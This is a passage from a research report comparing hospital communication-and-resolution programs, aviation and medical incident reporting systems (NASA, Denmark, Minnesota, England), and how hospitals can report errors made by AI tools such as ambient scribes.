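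The programs differ most from a general policy of apologizing in the last step. The hospital has to decide whether to pay or defend each case, because paying everyone with a bad outcome would soon use up its money or its doctors' goodwill, and defending every case would give patients little reason to trust its explanations. That decision depends on an honest investigation. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, recommend that the hospital's own patient safety leader oversee it. They argue that an inquiry focused on safety, and free of litigation delays, is more likely to uncover dangerous systems and professional misconduct by particular clinicians.

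MedStar Health, a Maryland health system, began using the CANDOR approach at ten hospitals in April 2014 and added support for staff involved in incidents, according to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Canadian guidelines let hospitals reimburse certain expenses without admitting liability (Pacian and Piekut, 2026, *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*). A patient could then get help with travel or lost wages while the investigation continued.

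### What happened to claims and costs

The Veterans Affairs hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, adopted an early disclosure program in 1987, after losing two expensive malpractice cases. It told families even about errors they might never have discovered, and helped them file claims. In *Risk Management: Extreme Honesty May Be the Best Policy*, Kraman and Hamm (1999) compared the hospital with similar veterans' hospitals from 1990 to 1996. Lexington was in the top quarter for number of claims but the bottom quarter for total payments. It had 88 claims and paid an average of about $15,600 on each.

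One would expect this pattern if disclosure leads to additional claims but makes them cheaper to settle. But veterans' hospitals are unusual because patients sue the federal government instead of the doctor, no jury hears the case, and an injured veteran may also qualify for disability benefits. The doctors in Lexington therefore had less to lose by disclosing than most American doctors do.

The University of Michigan Health System was a more ordinary setting in which to test disclosure, although it insured itself and so could decide quickly what to offer. It introduced its program in 2001 and 2002 and had it fully running by 2003. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined claims from 1995 to 2007.

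| Measure | Before the program | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time from claim to resolution | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%. The rate of total liability costs fell by 59%, as both payments to patients and legal expenses dropped. Unlike Lexington, Michigan had fewer claims as well as cheaper ones. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and Richard Boothman, a co-author, ran the program.

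Massachusetts researchers Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) added the missing comparison group in *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*. They tracked four hospitals before and after the programs started and compared their trends with those at similar hospitals without programs. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four. The programs did not significantly change trends in other outcomes, including time to resolution, and liability trends did not worsen at any hospital.

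The Massachusetts result is less impressive than Michigan's but is better evidence. It gives hospitals little reason to expect large savings from candor or to fear a surge in lawsuits. An earlier study of the same program, by Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), helps explain why costs did not rise. Of the events the program handled, 91% did not meet its criteria for compensation, and the median payment for the rest was $75,000. Only 5% of all events led to a claim or lawsuit.

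A later review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, counted five studies of communication and resolution. Three found fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling, and a fourth had less clear results on all of these. This count somewhat overstates the evidence for the programs, because the review's definition also includes apology laws, which do not require a hospital to investigate or offer anything. None of the 17 studies in this part of the review, which also covered other approaches, measured patient deaths or injuries.

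### Whether the programs caused the improvement

Malpractice claims were falling across the United States while hospitals were trying these programs. Schaffer, Jena and colleagues (2017) found that the rate of paid claims per doctor dropped by more than half between the early 1990s and the early 2010s. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that claims had generally declined in Michigan too during the later part of their study.

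The program's estimated effect depends heavily on the size of the wider decline in claims. If, for illustration, Michigan's claims would have fallen by a quarter without the program, from 7.03 to 5.27, the program would account only for the further drop to 4.52, a reduction of about 14% instead of 36%. The comparison hospitals in Massachusetts made it possible to adjust for such a decline, which may be one reason the effects there looked smaller.

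The hospitals that started early also differed from the rest. Lexington acted after two large losses, and a hospital that makes a change after an unusually bad period will often see its costs fall whatever it does. Michigan had a committed leader and the money to make its own offers. When a doctor and a hospital have different insurers, each insurer may want the other to pay, and the patient may wait for an offer while they argue. The Massachusetts hospitals also volunteered, so even that study cannot show what would happen if a legislature required every hospital to run a program.

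Reluctant hospitals might adopt only the parts of a disclosure program that suit them. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, by a group that includes hospitals with such programs, acknowledges that hospitals implement them inconsistently and calls for standard measures of what patients experience. The group also found that clinicians and organizations worry about the legal and reputational risk of collecting those measures, and this worry can make the programs hard to evaluate.

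Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that 25 years of experience have shown how hard it is to make truth-telling a reliable practice. They say people naturally minimize what went wrong and hope it will be forgotten. Even a hospital with a good written protocol depends on someone deciding to start it.

### What patients wanted and what they received

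Poor communication after an injury often leaves patients and families feeling alone, afraid and confused, according to *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills by Crowdsourced Laypeople*. For *Patients' Experiences With Communication-and-Resolution Programs After Medical Injury*, Moore, Bismark and Mello (2017) interviewed 27 patients, three family members and ten staff at three US hospitals with these programs. Of the 30 patients and relatives, 18 described their experience with the programs as positive overall.

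The patients and relatives wanted the doctor responsible for the care to listen without interrupting. They were more satisfied when the conversations, including those about money, were not adversarial. Still, 35 of the 40 people interviewed thought it helped to include the patient's lawyer. Sixteen of the 30 patients and relatives considered their compensation adequate, but 17 said the hospital had not been proactive enough in offering it, although a prompt offer is one of the main promises of these programs.

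The widest gap concerned prevention. Patients and relatives strongly wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent a recurrence, but 24 of the 30 said they had received no information about it. They could not tell whether the hospital had made changes without mentioning them or had made none. The Massachusetts hospitals appeared to follow their protocol well, but program staff had recorded most of the data, and staff records can give a more favorable picture than patients' accounts.

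Thirty people at three hospitals cannot represent patients everywhere, and all of them had at least reached a program. Some of the English families had not. Eight months after their father died, one person wrote, "I still do not know who was looking after him". They were asking for the sequence of events on a single night, which the hospital could probably have reconstructed without deciding whether anyone was at fault.

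Claims are an incomplete measure of success for hospital programs, as they are for apology laws. In the Michigan figures, a patient who accepted too little because nobody suggested consulting a lawyer would look the same as one who got a full explanation and a fair offer. An independent reviewer could tell them apart by assessing a sample of offers.

### Who the "patient" is when an AI system causes harm

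A hospital nearly always knows whom it treated and how to reach them, but an AI developer may not know whom its system has harmed. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, the developer may have the user's email address but no way of knowing whether the user acted on the advice. A bystander doesn't have an account. If the false Philadelphia tip had led detectives to an innocent neighbor, Anthropic could have told the police but might never have learned the neighbor's name. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the developer can tell that company, but the people harmed may be those whose data the company holds, and the company may prefer not to tell them. The UK Bill covers a small part of this problem. Under its clause on contractors, a private company that supplied defective software to a public authority could owe a duty of candor to an inquiry if the defects significantly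 affected the public, but it would not have to tell the people affected. A duty modeled on medicine would have to require the developer to notify whoever it can reach, and require any organization it notifies to pass the notice on to the people harmed.

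## Confidential and public reporting systems in medicine and aviation

Reporting systems exist to warn other hospitals about errors that a hospital might otherwise explain only to the harmed patient. Few governments have fully adopted the public and protected tracks that *To Err Is Human* proposed, but several countries and industries have tried parts of the plan.

### The two-track proposal

The Institute of Medicine wanted all states to collect standardized reports of deaths and serious injuries, starting with hospitals, and to publish what they learned. It considered hospitals' requests for confidentiality inappropriate in these cases because the public has a right to know about unsafe conditions.

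The second track was for near misses and minor injuries, which hospitals and staff would report voluntarily and confidentially. The law would protect these reports from use in lawsuits. Analysts could pool the reports to spot faults that occurred too rarely at any one hospital for its staff to recognize a pattern.

The Mayo Clinic's colonoscopy case, in which the clinic found a woman's cancer 18 months late, would belong on the first track. If a nurse had noticed the mislaid biopsy result the next day, the same faults would have gone on the second. Protection would therefore depend partly on luck, which is the severity bias that Marx criticized. The Institute divided events this way for practical reasons. Serious harm is easier to identify and harder to hide, and a state can analyze a short list of events properly.

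Existing state programs gave little reason for confidence. Colorado's received 17 reports in its first two years, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. Few states combined their reports to look for trends, often because they lacked money. The Institute also cited experts who thought all reporting was voluntary in practice, since hospitals can avoid reporting even when the law requires it.

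Congress created a version of the protected reporting system in 2005 but never created the nationwide public one. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report some kinds of harm, only one more state than in 2008, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

### How NASA's aviation system works

The model for the protected track came from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other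 airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA paid the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules, and the system's director, Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes the processing:

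1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else writes an account of what happened. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and phone number. NASA does not accept anonymous reports, because its analysts may need to call with questions.
2. Two experts screen each report within three days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it with the names still attached to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the accident investigators.
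3. For all other reports, analysts match accounts of the same event and classify what went wrong.
4. NASA deletes names, companies and other identifying details. A report might place the event at "Airport ZZZ", which AOPA, a pilots' association, describes as an in-joke among pilots. NASA stamps the identification strip, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
5. NASA sends an alert about a serious hazard to whoever can fix it, sometimes after a single report. It also publishes reports without identities in a searchable database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

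The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report if the FAA learns of the event some other way. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, reports it to NASA, and then hears from the FAA, which saw the flight on radar. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the license if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence, nor does it cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

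The system therefore combines confidentiality with a safe harbor, but neither prevents someone the pilot has harmed from suing. AOPA acknowledges that some pilots file reports to get the immunity the waiver provides, but these reports can still reveal a confusing chart or a badly worded instruction.

According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

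The effect of the alerts is harder to establish. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016) gives the outcomes of 2,212 alerts issued between 2006 and 2015. Recipients answered 42% of them. In 21% of those answers, recipients had acted because of the alert, in another 11% they had started to, and in 22% they disputed the facts. NASA therefore knew of completed action after only about 9% of its alerts, although some recipients may have acted without replying.

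NASA cannot order anyone to act, and it avoids recommending specific solutions because it wants reporters to see it as an "honest broker". The Institute of Medicine noted that NASA had been warning about confusing aircraft call signs for 23 years without anyone finding a permanent fix. Because NASA removes identities from the reports, an airline also cannot find its own problems in the database. In 1997, the FAA began testing a second kind of program to deal with this, in which employees send identified reports to a committee of representatives from the airline, the staff and the FAA.

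NASA's system is not for accountability or enforcement, according to Hooey's slides. Aviation has other institutions for those purposes. The National Transportation Safety Board was already investigating accidents when NASA began collecting near misses, and the FAA can punish violations that it discovers independently. Confidential reporting has therefore lasted for 50 years alongside public investigation, and its record does not show that it would work as well without such investigation.

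### The hospital copy

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, asked NASA for advice in 1997 and later paid it to run a similar system, the Patient Safety Reporting System (PSRS). SpaceNews announced the system's national rollout in 2002. Anyone working in a VA hospital could send NASA a form with a removable identification strip, and NASA would circulate bulletins without saying where the events had happened. According to NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, the PSRS accepted reports of deaths and serious injuries as well as close calls, unlike the aviation system.

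The VA also had its own confidential, non-punitive reporting system, which became the main one. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems* described NASA's version as a "safety valve" for events that staff would not report elsewhere. By early 2009, the VA's internal system held 427,900 safety reports and more than 14,700 root cause analyses, which are structured investigations of why an event happened. It had passed a million entries by late 2020, according to the center's *About the National Center for Patient Safety*. The VA now shares a reporting system with the military's health service, according to the Military Health System's *Joint Patient Safety Reporting* (2023).

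NASA still offers its hospital service, but only by prior arrangement with a health care organization. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* does not mention the VA and says that the site is "under revision". The service copied NASA's aviation reporting system but never became as central to medicine as that system is to aviation.

Low use of NASA's hospital reporting system could mean that staff trusted the internal system enough not to need an outside one. But the NASA system also lacked the aviation system's strongest incentive to report. The FAA both licenses and punishes pilots, so its promise to waive penalties for those who report removes most of what a pilot fears from the government. A nurse may fear an employer, a state licensing board and a patient's lawyer, and NASA could not offer a waiver from any of them. Proposals to copy the aviation system for AI incidents face the same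 difficulty, since several authorities may have a claim against the same developer.

Hospitals' problems are also more local than aviation's. A badly drawn approach chart endangers every airline that uses it, but a nurse who reports a broken infusion pump needs someone on the ward to replace it. Healthcare IT News' *Another Look*, by a physician at UCSF Medical Center, describes how early safety campaigners, impressed by aviation, told hospital staff to report everything. Many nurses did, but few doctors did, so the reports gave an incomplete picture of the hospital's hazards. Aviation's system was then receiving about 40,000 reports a year for the whole country. A single medical center may receive thousands, too many to investigate thoroughly, according to *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems*.

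### Denmark and Minnesota

Denmark and Minnesota, which have similar populations, both passed laws in 2003 requiring reports of medical harm, but they made opposite choices about confidentiality.

| | Denmark | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Individual health professionals | Hospitals |
| What they must report | A broad range of adverse events and near misses | A fixed list of grave events, originally 27, such as surgery on the wrong body part |
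| What the public sees | National lessons and statistics, without the reporter's identity | The number of events of each type at each named hospital |
| Protection for staff | No discipline, regulatory sanction or criminal penalty as a result of reporting | No comparable promise in the public listing |
| Required follow-up | Local analysis, with lessons shared nationally | An analysis of causes and a plan to correct them |

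Danish law requires medical staff to report and protects them when they do. Americans debating the issue usually tie confidentiality to voluntary reporting. The Institute of Medicine, for example, recommended that voluntary reports be confidential and mandatory ones public. The Danish protection covers only the act of reporting, so if a patient complains about the same event, the authorities can still investigate using other evidence.

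EU aviation rules require pilots, controllers, ground staff and others to report safety events to their organization within 72 hours, with legal protections for the information, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. EASA also takes voluntary confidential reports of suspected malpractice from individuals, who might not want to send them through their employer.

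Minnesota's law is close to the Institute's first track. A patient can look up a hospital and see that it left an object inside someone during surgery, but the listing does not include the hospital's full analysis of the cause. Other hospitals may need that analysis more than the number of cases. Publicity gives the hospital's managers a reason to prevent another case. Denmark instead relies on local managers and health authorities to act on staff reports.

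### Why more reports do not prove safer care

Reports rose in both Denmark and Minnesota. Denmark received fewer than 6,000 in 2004 and well over 100,000 a year a decade later. Minnesota's first public report, in January 2005, listed 99 events, and by the early 2020s its hospitals were reporting more than 500 a year.

These numbers do not show that Danish patients were in greater danger or that care in either place got worse. Denmark extended its system from hospitals to nursing homes, family doctors and pharmacies in 2010, and to patients and relatives the following year. Minnesota widened its definitions in 2007, and its count more than doubled the following year. Both trends show that hospital staff will keep reporting under very different rules. Minnesota's figures are evidence against the prediction that publicity stops reporting altogether, but they cannot show how many events hospitals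 did not report.

The number of incident reports depends on both how often things go wrong and how often people report them. A ward where staff report 25 of 50 errors is safer than one where they report 10 of 100, although it has more reports. Reports could also rise because errors had doubled and staff were just as candid as before. EASA interprets a high reporting rate as a sign of a mature safety culture, which may be right, because staff who trust their managers report more. In EASA's data, European reports reached a record of at least 350,000 in 2024, but the rate had stayed between 32 and 35 per 1,000 airport movements for four years, so recent growth mostly reflected more flights.

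According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, near-miss reporting is based on the assumptions that many near misses with the same causes usually precede a serious accident, and that witnesses can describe conditions others would miss. If both are true, reports can help a hospital prevent harm, provided someone uses them. Studies disagree on whether hospitals with more reporting have better results. *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems* cites one study that found no link between reporting rates and measures such as mortality, and another in which near misses and adverse events fell at one institution after it introduced a reporting system.

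### How much harm the systems capture

An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by finding the harm independently and then checking whether the hospital knew about it. The inspector general's two studies of Medicare patients did this, using medical records to find the harm.

| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed by their care | 27% | 25% |
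| Where the inspector general looked for a record | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
| Harm events with no record | 86% | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
| Events that hospitals reported to states | 3 of the 35 that state rules covered | 1 of the 8 recorded events that state rules covered |

HHS OIG says the fall from 86% to 49% suggests a large improvement, but staff may have been no more willing to report in 2018 than in 2008. The second study also counted events that hospitals had found in other ways, mainly record reviews (54% of recorded events) and live patient monitoring (40%), as Fierce Healthcare reported. Hospitals may have come to rely less on staff reports, much as AI developers can find incidents by searching their logs.

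The earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, gives the clearest evidence on why staff stay silent. It found that for 61% of all harm events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported that time. Fear could explain some of the second group but is a less plausible explanation for the first. Staff reported only two of even the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability, according to HealthExec's *OIG*.

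According to AHRQ PSNet, clinicians' reasons for not reporting events include the time a report takes and fear that it will be used in performance reviews or lawsuits. Legal protection can address that fear. A shorter form and a clearer definition of harm would probably do more to reduce the time needed and to help staff recognize events they now miss.

In both studies, hospitals failed to report events to their states as required. The unreported events in the later study included two that contributed to patients' deaths. One patient had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. The hospital had recorded the event, but its staff could not confirm whether they had told the state. HHS OIG concluded that confusion about the rules probably explains some of these failures. A public list like Minnesota's omits any event that hospitals don't report, so a patient who uses it to compare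 two hospitals may choose the one that reports less fully.

The share of patients harmed barely changed over the decade. Reviewers measured it from medical records, so a change in how openly staff reported incidents would not have affected it, which makes it a better guide to safety than any count of reports.

### England's "safe space"

England applies strong confidentiality to investigations of serious harm, an area where the Institute of Medicine wanted openness. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has operated independently since October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. It investigates selected safety problems across the health system and publishes its findings, but does not assign blame or liability. It offers protection to people who give it information, though it can also compel them to do so.

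The protection, known as the "safe space", covers non-public material that the body holds for an investigation, including what staff said in interviews and the notes taken. Disclosing this material without authority is a crime. The patient's original medical records remain available from the hospital as usual, so the rule, like the American peer-review privilege, protects the review but not the underlying facts.

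Investigators may still disclose protected material to someone who needs it to address a serious and continuing safety risk. Anyone else can apply to the High Court, which must decide whether the interests of justice outweigh the damage disclosure could do to investigations and to efforts to improve safety. The government had planned to give coroners easier access, but the House of Lords objected, and coroners must also apply to the court.

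Patient groups, including the charity Action against Medical Accidents, objected that investigators could learn something about a patient's care and be unable to tell the patient or the family. They wanted an exception for information about the patient's own treatment. The hospital still has a separate duty of candor to the family, but that helps only if the hospital has the same information and is willing to share it. If a nurse told only the investigators that a doctor had ignored an alarm, the family might never hear of it. Supporters reply that without protection the nurse might not have mentioned the alarm, and the investigators could not have warned other hospitals about it in their published report.

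Secrecy is harder to justify in England's investigations than in NASA's reporting system. NASA's reports mostly concern flights on which nobody was hurt, and NASA passes accident reports to the authorities with names attached. England's investigators often investigate deaths and serious injuries, and the families have a much stronger claim to an explanation.

The body's independence is also in doubt. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, and the government accepted. Dissolving the body requires legislation because Parliament created it. Even if the law preserves the safe space, staff would be speaking to a branch of the regulator, the arrangement that American pilots distrusted in 1975.

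### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient waiting for a scan. Vaught could not find it in the automated drug cabinet, overrode a safeguard and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. Murphey received the drug and died. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as it came to light. The hospital should have reported the error to regulators but did not, and it reached a confidential settlement with the family. Regulators learned of the death from an anonymous tip the following year.

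Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 a jury convicted her of the lesser offense of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge imposed three years of probation.

Under Marx's classification, the case depends on how one sees the override. The defense argued that nurses at Vanderbilt often had to override the cabinet at the time, which would make the override at-risk behavior that the hospital had come to accept. Prosecutors emphasized the warnings Vaught had missed, including one on the vial's cap. The jury did not convict her on the reckless charge, which suggests that it did not see a deliberate choice to endanger the patient, but criminal law can also punish negligence.

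The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. This is plausible, since a nurse who spoke up was prosecuted while the hospital that kept quiet faced no criminal charge. But there seems to be no reliable count showing that reporting fell. The pandemic and staff shortages were also changing hospital work in 2022, so even a clear drop that year would be hard to attribute to the verdict. A researcher could compare reports of medication errors with errors found independently in patients' records, in Tennessee and elsewhere, before and after the trial.

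Kentucky's legislature did not wait for such evidence before shielding health workers, in 2024, from criminal liability for errors in care, except in cases of gross negligence or willful or malicious misconduct. Other forms of protection would have done little for Vaught. A hospital's just culture policy does not bind a prosecutor, and the protections of NASA's aviation reporting system do not cover accidents or crimes. Denmark's law bars criminal penalties that result from a report, but a Danish prosecutor could still have relied on the drug cabinet's records, which are separate from any report.

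## Reporting AI errors in hospitals

When an AI tool contributes to a mistake in a hospital, staff can report it through the systems they already use for drug errors and broken equipment. Those systems depend on someone noticing the mistake and knowing that AI was involved, and staff often miss one or both.

### One faulty note, from the visit to the report

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. In an example from Alberta Doctors' Digest, a patient sees a family doctor about pain in the right knee, but the scribe records the left. The error then spreads to an X-ray request and a surgical referral.

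If this happened at a clinic run by a US hospital, several people could catch the error, but each might miss it or correct it without leaving a record.

1. The scribe drafts the note without any warning. As Healthcare Dive reports, a scribe resolves an unclear remark silently, where a human assistant might ask.
2. The doctor reviews and signs the note. A malpractice insurer quoted by Healthcare Dive warns that doctors may review drafts less carefully as they come to rely on them.
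3. The X-ray technician prepares to image the left knee. If the patient objects, the technician may correct the request and move on. This is a near miss, but nobody has reported it.
4. A nurse in the surgeon's office notices the discrepancy and files a safety report. The doctor's signature is on the note, so the nurse describes a doctor's mistake. The patient may not know that software wrote the note.
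5. A patient safety officer reads the report, reminds the doctor to check notes carefully and closes the case. The scribe's vendor never hears about it.

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) warn in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper, that staff who are unaware of an AI tool may fail to report an event or may attribute it to something else. An officer reviewing the event could then blame a frontline worker for what may be a fault in the software.

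Clinicians describe AI errors outside hospital reporting systems. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) found 2,267 passages about scribe incidents in 162 Reddit threads, nearly half of them in a family medicine forum. The posts are hard to verify, and the people who wrote them may also have filed safety reports.

A hospital can look for errors itself instead of waiting for reports. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes but evaluated only 356 of them, fewer than 5%. They rated each error by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it, which avoids the severity bias of judging errors by their outcomes.

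### How often doctors miss the error

Hospitals often rely on doctors to catch errors in AI drafts. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a MedStar Health center that studies how people use medical technology, said that 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. The figure appears to come from a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 by Biro and colleagues, including researchers at MedStar.

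The study gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccine advice, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

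At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits. Ratwani's 75% matches the share who missed the error in the case of the child with diabetes, which only five physicians caught. The average share who missed an error was lower, about two-thirds, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

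The sample was small. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. It also cannot show how often they would miss errors in ordinary work. Fewer than four in 18 real drafts may contain errors, but the researchers noted that people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

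Larger studies have also found that doctors follow bad advice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

These results show that legal protection cannot lead physicians to report errors they do not notice. The 15 physicians who did not realize that the reply about the child was wrong would not have reported it even if confidentiality or privilege had protected their reports.

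### The flags at Duke and MedStar

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, some built in-house and some bought. In March 2026, it was adding a flag to its existing safety reporting system so that staff could mark an event as involving AI. Joyce and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. A clinical reviewer with AI expertise and a monitor from the AI governance team join the hospital's usual review.
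2. They work with the tool's "clinical owner" and "model owner", who are the people accountable for it, to find the root cause.
3. The reviewer records the severity, the cause, the steps to reduce the risk and the potential for harm, even if no harm occurred.
4. The owners make the changes, and the reviewers refer severe events to the leaders of AI governance as needed.

A separate inbox collects concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use. Dashboards show leaders how often problems occur by tool, location and severity.

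If the nurse in the knee case ticked the flag, the reviewers could look for similar mistakes in the scribe's other notes. Duke's procedure also makes someone responsible for each fix, which many initiatives from the French M&M conferences did not do. But Joyce and colleagues, one of whom runs Duke's AI governance program, do not report how many events staff have flagged or whether the fixes worked.

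MedStar's reporting system lets staff flag a possible AI safety issue. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" that is "not going to catch a whole lot", because frontline staff may blame a problem on something other than the AI. A flag helps a hospital send a report to the right reviewers, but only after someone has recognized AI's part in the event.

Hospitals can reduce this dependence on the reporter. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in use. A safety officer could check each report against the inventory, see that the clinic uses an AI scribe, and ask whether the scribe wrote "left knee". MedStar is also working toward repeated tests of its AI tools, modeled on an existing evaluation of clinical decision-support software. These tests could find faults that no doctor or patient has noticed.

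### ECRI's network and the case for voluntary reports

A hospital's own review may still miss a fault that occurs only once or twice at each site. The patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network on 25 August to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they send hazard reports to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators.

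ECRI published a survey with the announcement. It had 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading | 31% |
| They had not encountered one | 34% |
| They were unsure whether they had | 35% |
| An AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision | 9% |

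The 35% were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong output, not whether an error had reached a patient. Their uncertainty is notable because the group surveyed was made up mostly of safety and compliance leaders. The survey cannot give an error rate because it counts people, so a leader who knew of 50 errors counts the same as one who knew of a single error.

The network promises to keep reports confidential but does not promise them legal privilege. ECRI separately runs a patient safety organization, which can receive privileged reports, and encourages hospitals to use such organizations too.

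The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops guidance with hospitals and technology companies, also favor confidential reporting. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), they ask hospitals to record AI-related harm and near misses in their internal incident systems, then, where appropriate, to send de-identified details through a patient safety organization or another existing channel. If the tool is a regulated medical device, hospitals should use the reporting routes of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so that route may not exist for an AI scribe.

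The guidance calls for voluntary, "blinded" reporting, in which other hospitals do not learn where the event happened. It argues that this lets hospitals learn from one another without a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. Unlike the Institute of Medicine's two-track plan, it recommends the same approach for harm and near misses, although existing state reporting rules may still apply.

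Its section on reporting does not mention telling the injured patient. A hospital could also satisfy the Joint Commission's older disclosure rule without mentioning the software. The Joint Commission has since started a certification in responsible AI use, which is also voluntary, according to 24x7.

### What a useful report contains

Existing reports about AI devices often lack the detail needed to explain what went wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. They point out that these reports do not show how often people used the device and rarely distinguish the AI's contribution from problems with hardware, data transfer or users.

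The table shows what investigators would need in the knee case.

| Field | Knee case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | The scribe's name, software version and last update | An update may have introduced the fault |
| Input | The recording of the patient saying "right knee" | It shows whether the patient misspoke or the scribe made the error |
| Output | The original draft, before anyone edited it | The scribe may write a different note from the same conversation next time |
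| User response | The doctor signed without edits, and the technician corrected the X-ray request | It shows which human checks failed and which worked |
| Number of uses | How many notes the scribe drafted at the clinic that month | It turns a count of errors into a rate |

AI software is updated often, so an error report that names only the product could lead a hospital to investigate a version that no longer exists. A 2026 analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite found that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

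The number of uses matters just as much. Ten notes naming the wrong knee would be alarming among 1,000, but ten among 100,000 might be fewer than doctors write without AI. This rate would still leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the hospital would also need to check a random sample of notes.

Research in Kenya shows why a report should record the AI's output, the user's response and the effect on the patient separately. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 clinics where a language model gave advice and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Counting only injuries would have missed the harmful advice that reached the records, even though the trial suggests the system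 was less dangerous to patients than a count of bad outputs alone would indicate.

Asking a nurse to fill in all five fields would probably discourage reporting, since staff already complain about how long reports take. The nurse could describe what happened, and the hospital's software could attach the version, recording, draft and usage count automatically. That would work only if the vendor keeps those records and lets the hospital see them.

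### The hospital has the event and the vendor has the model

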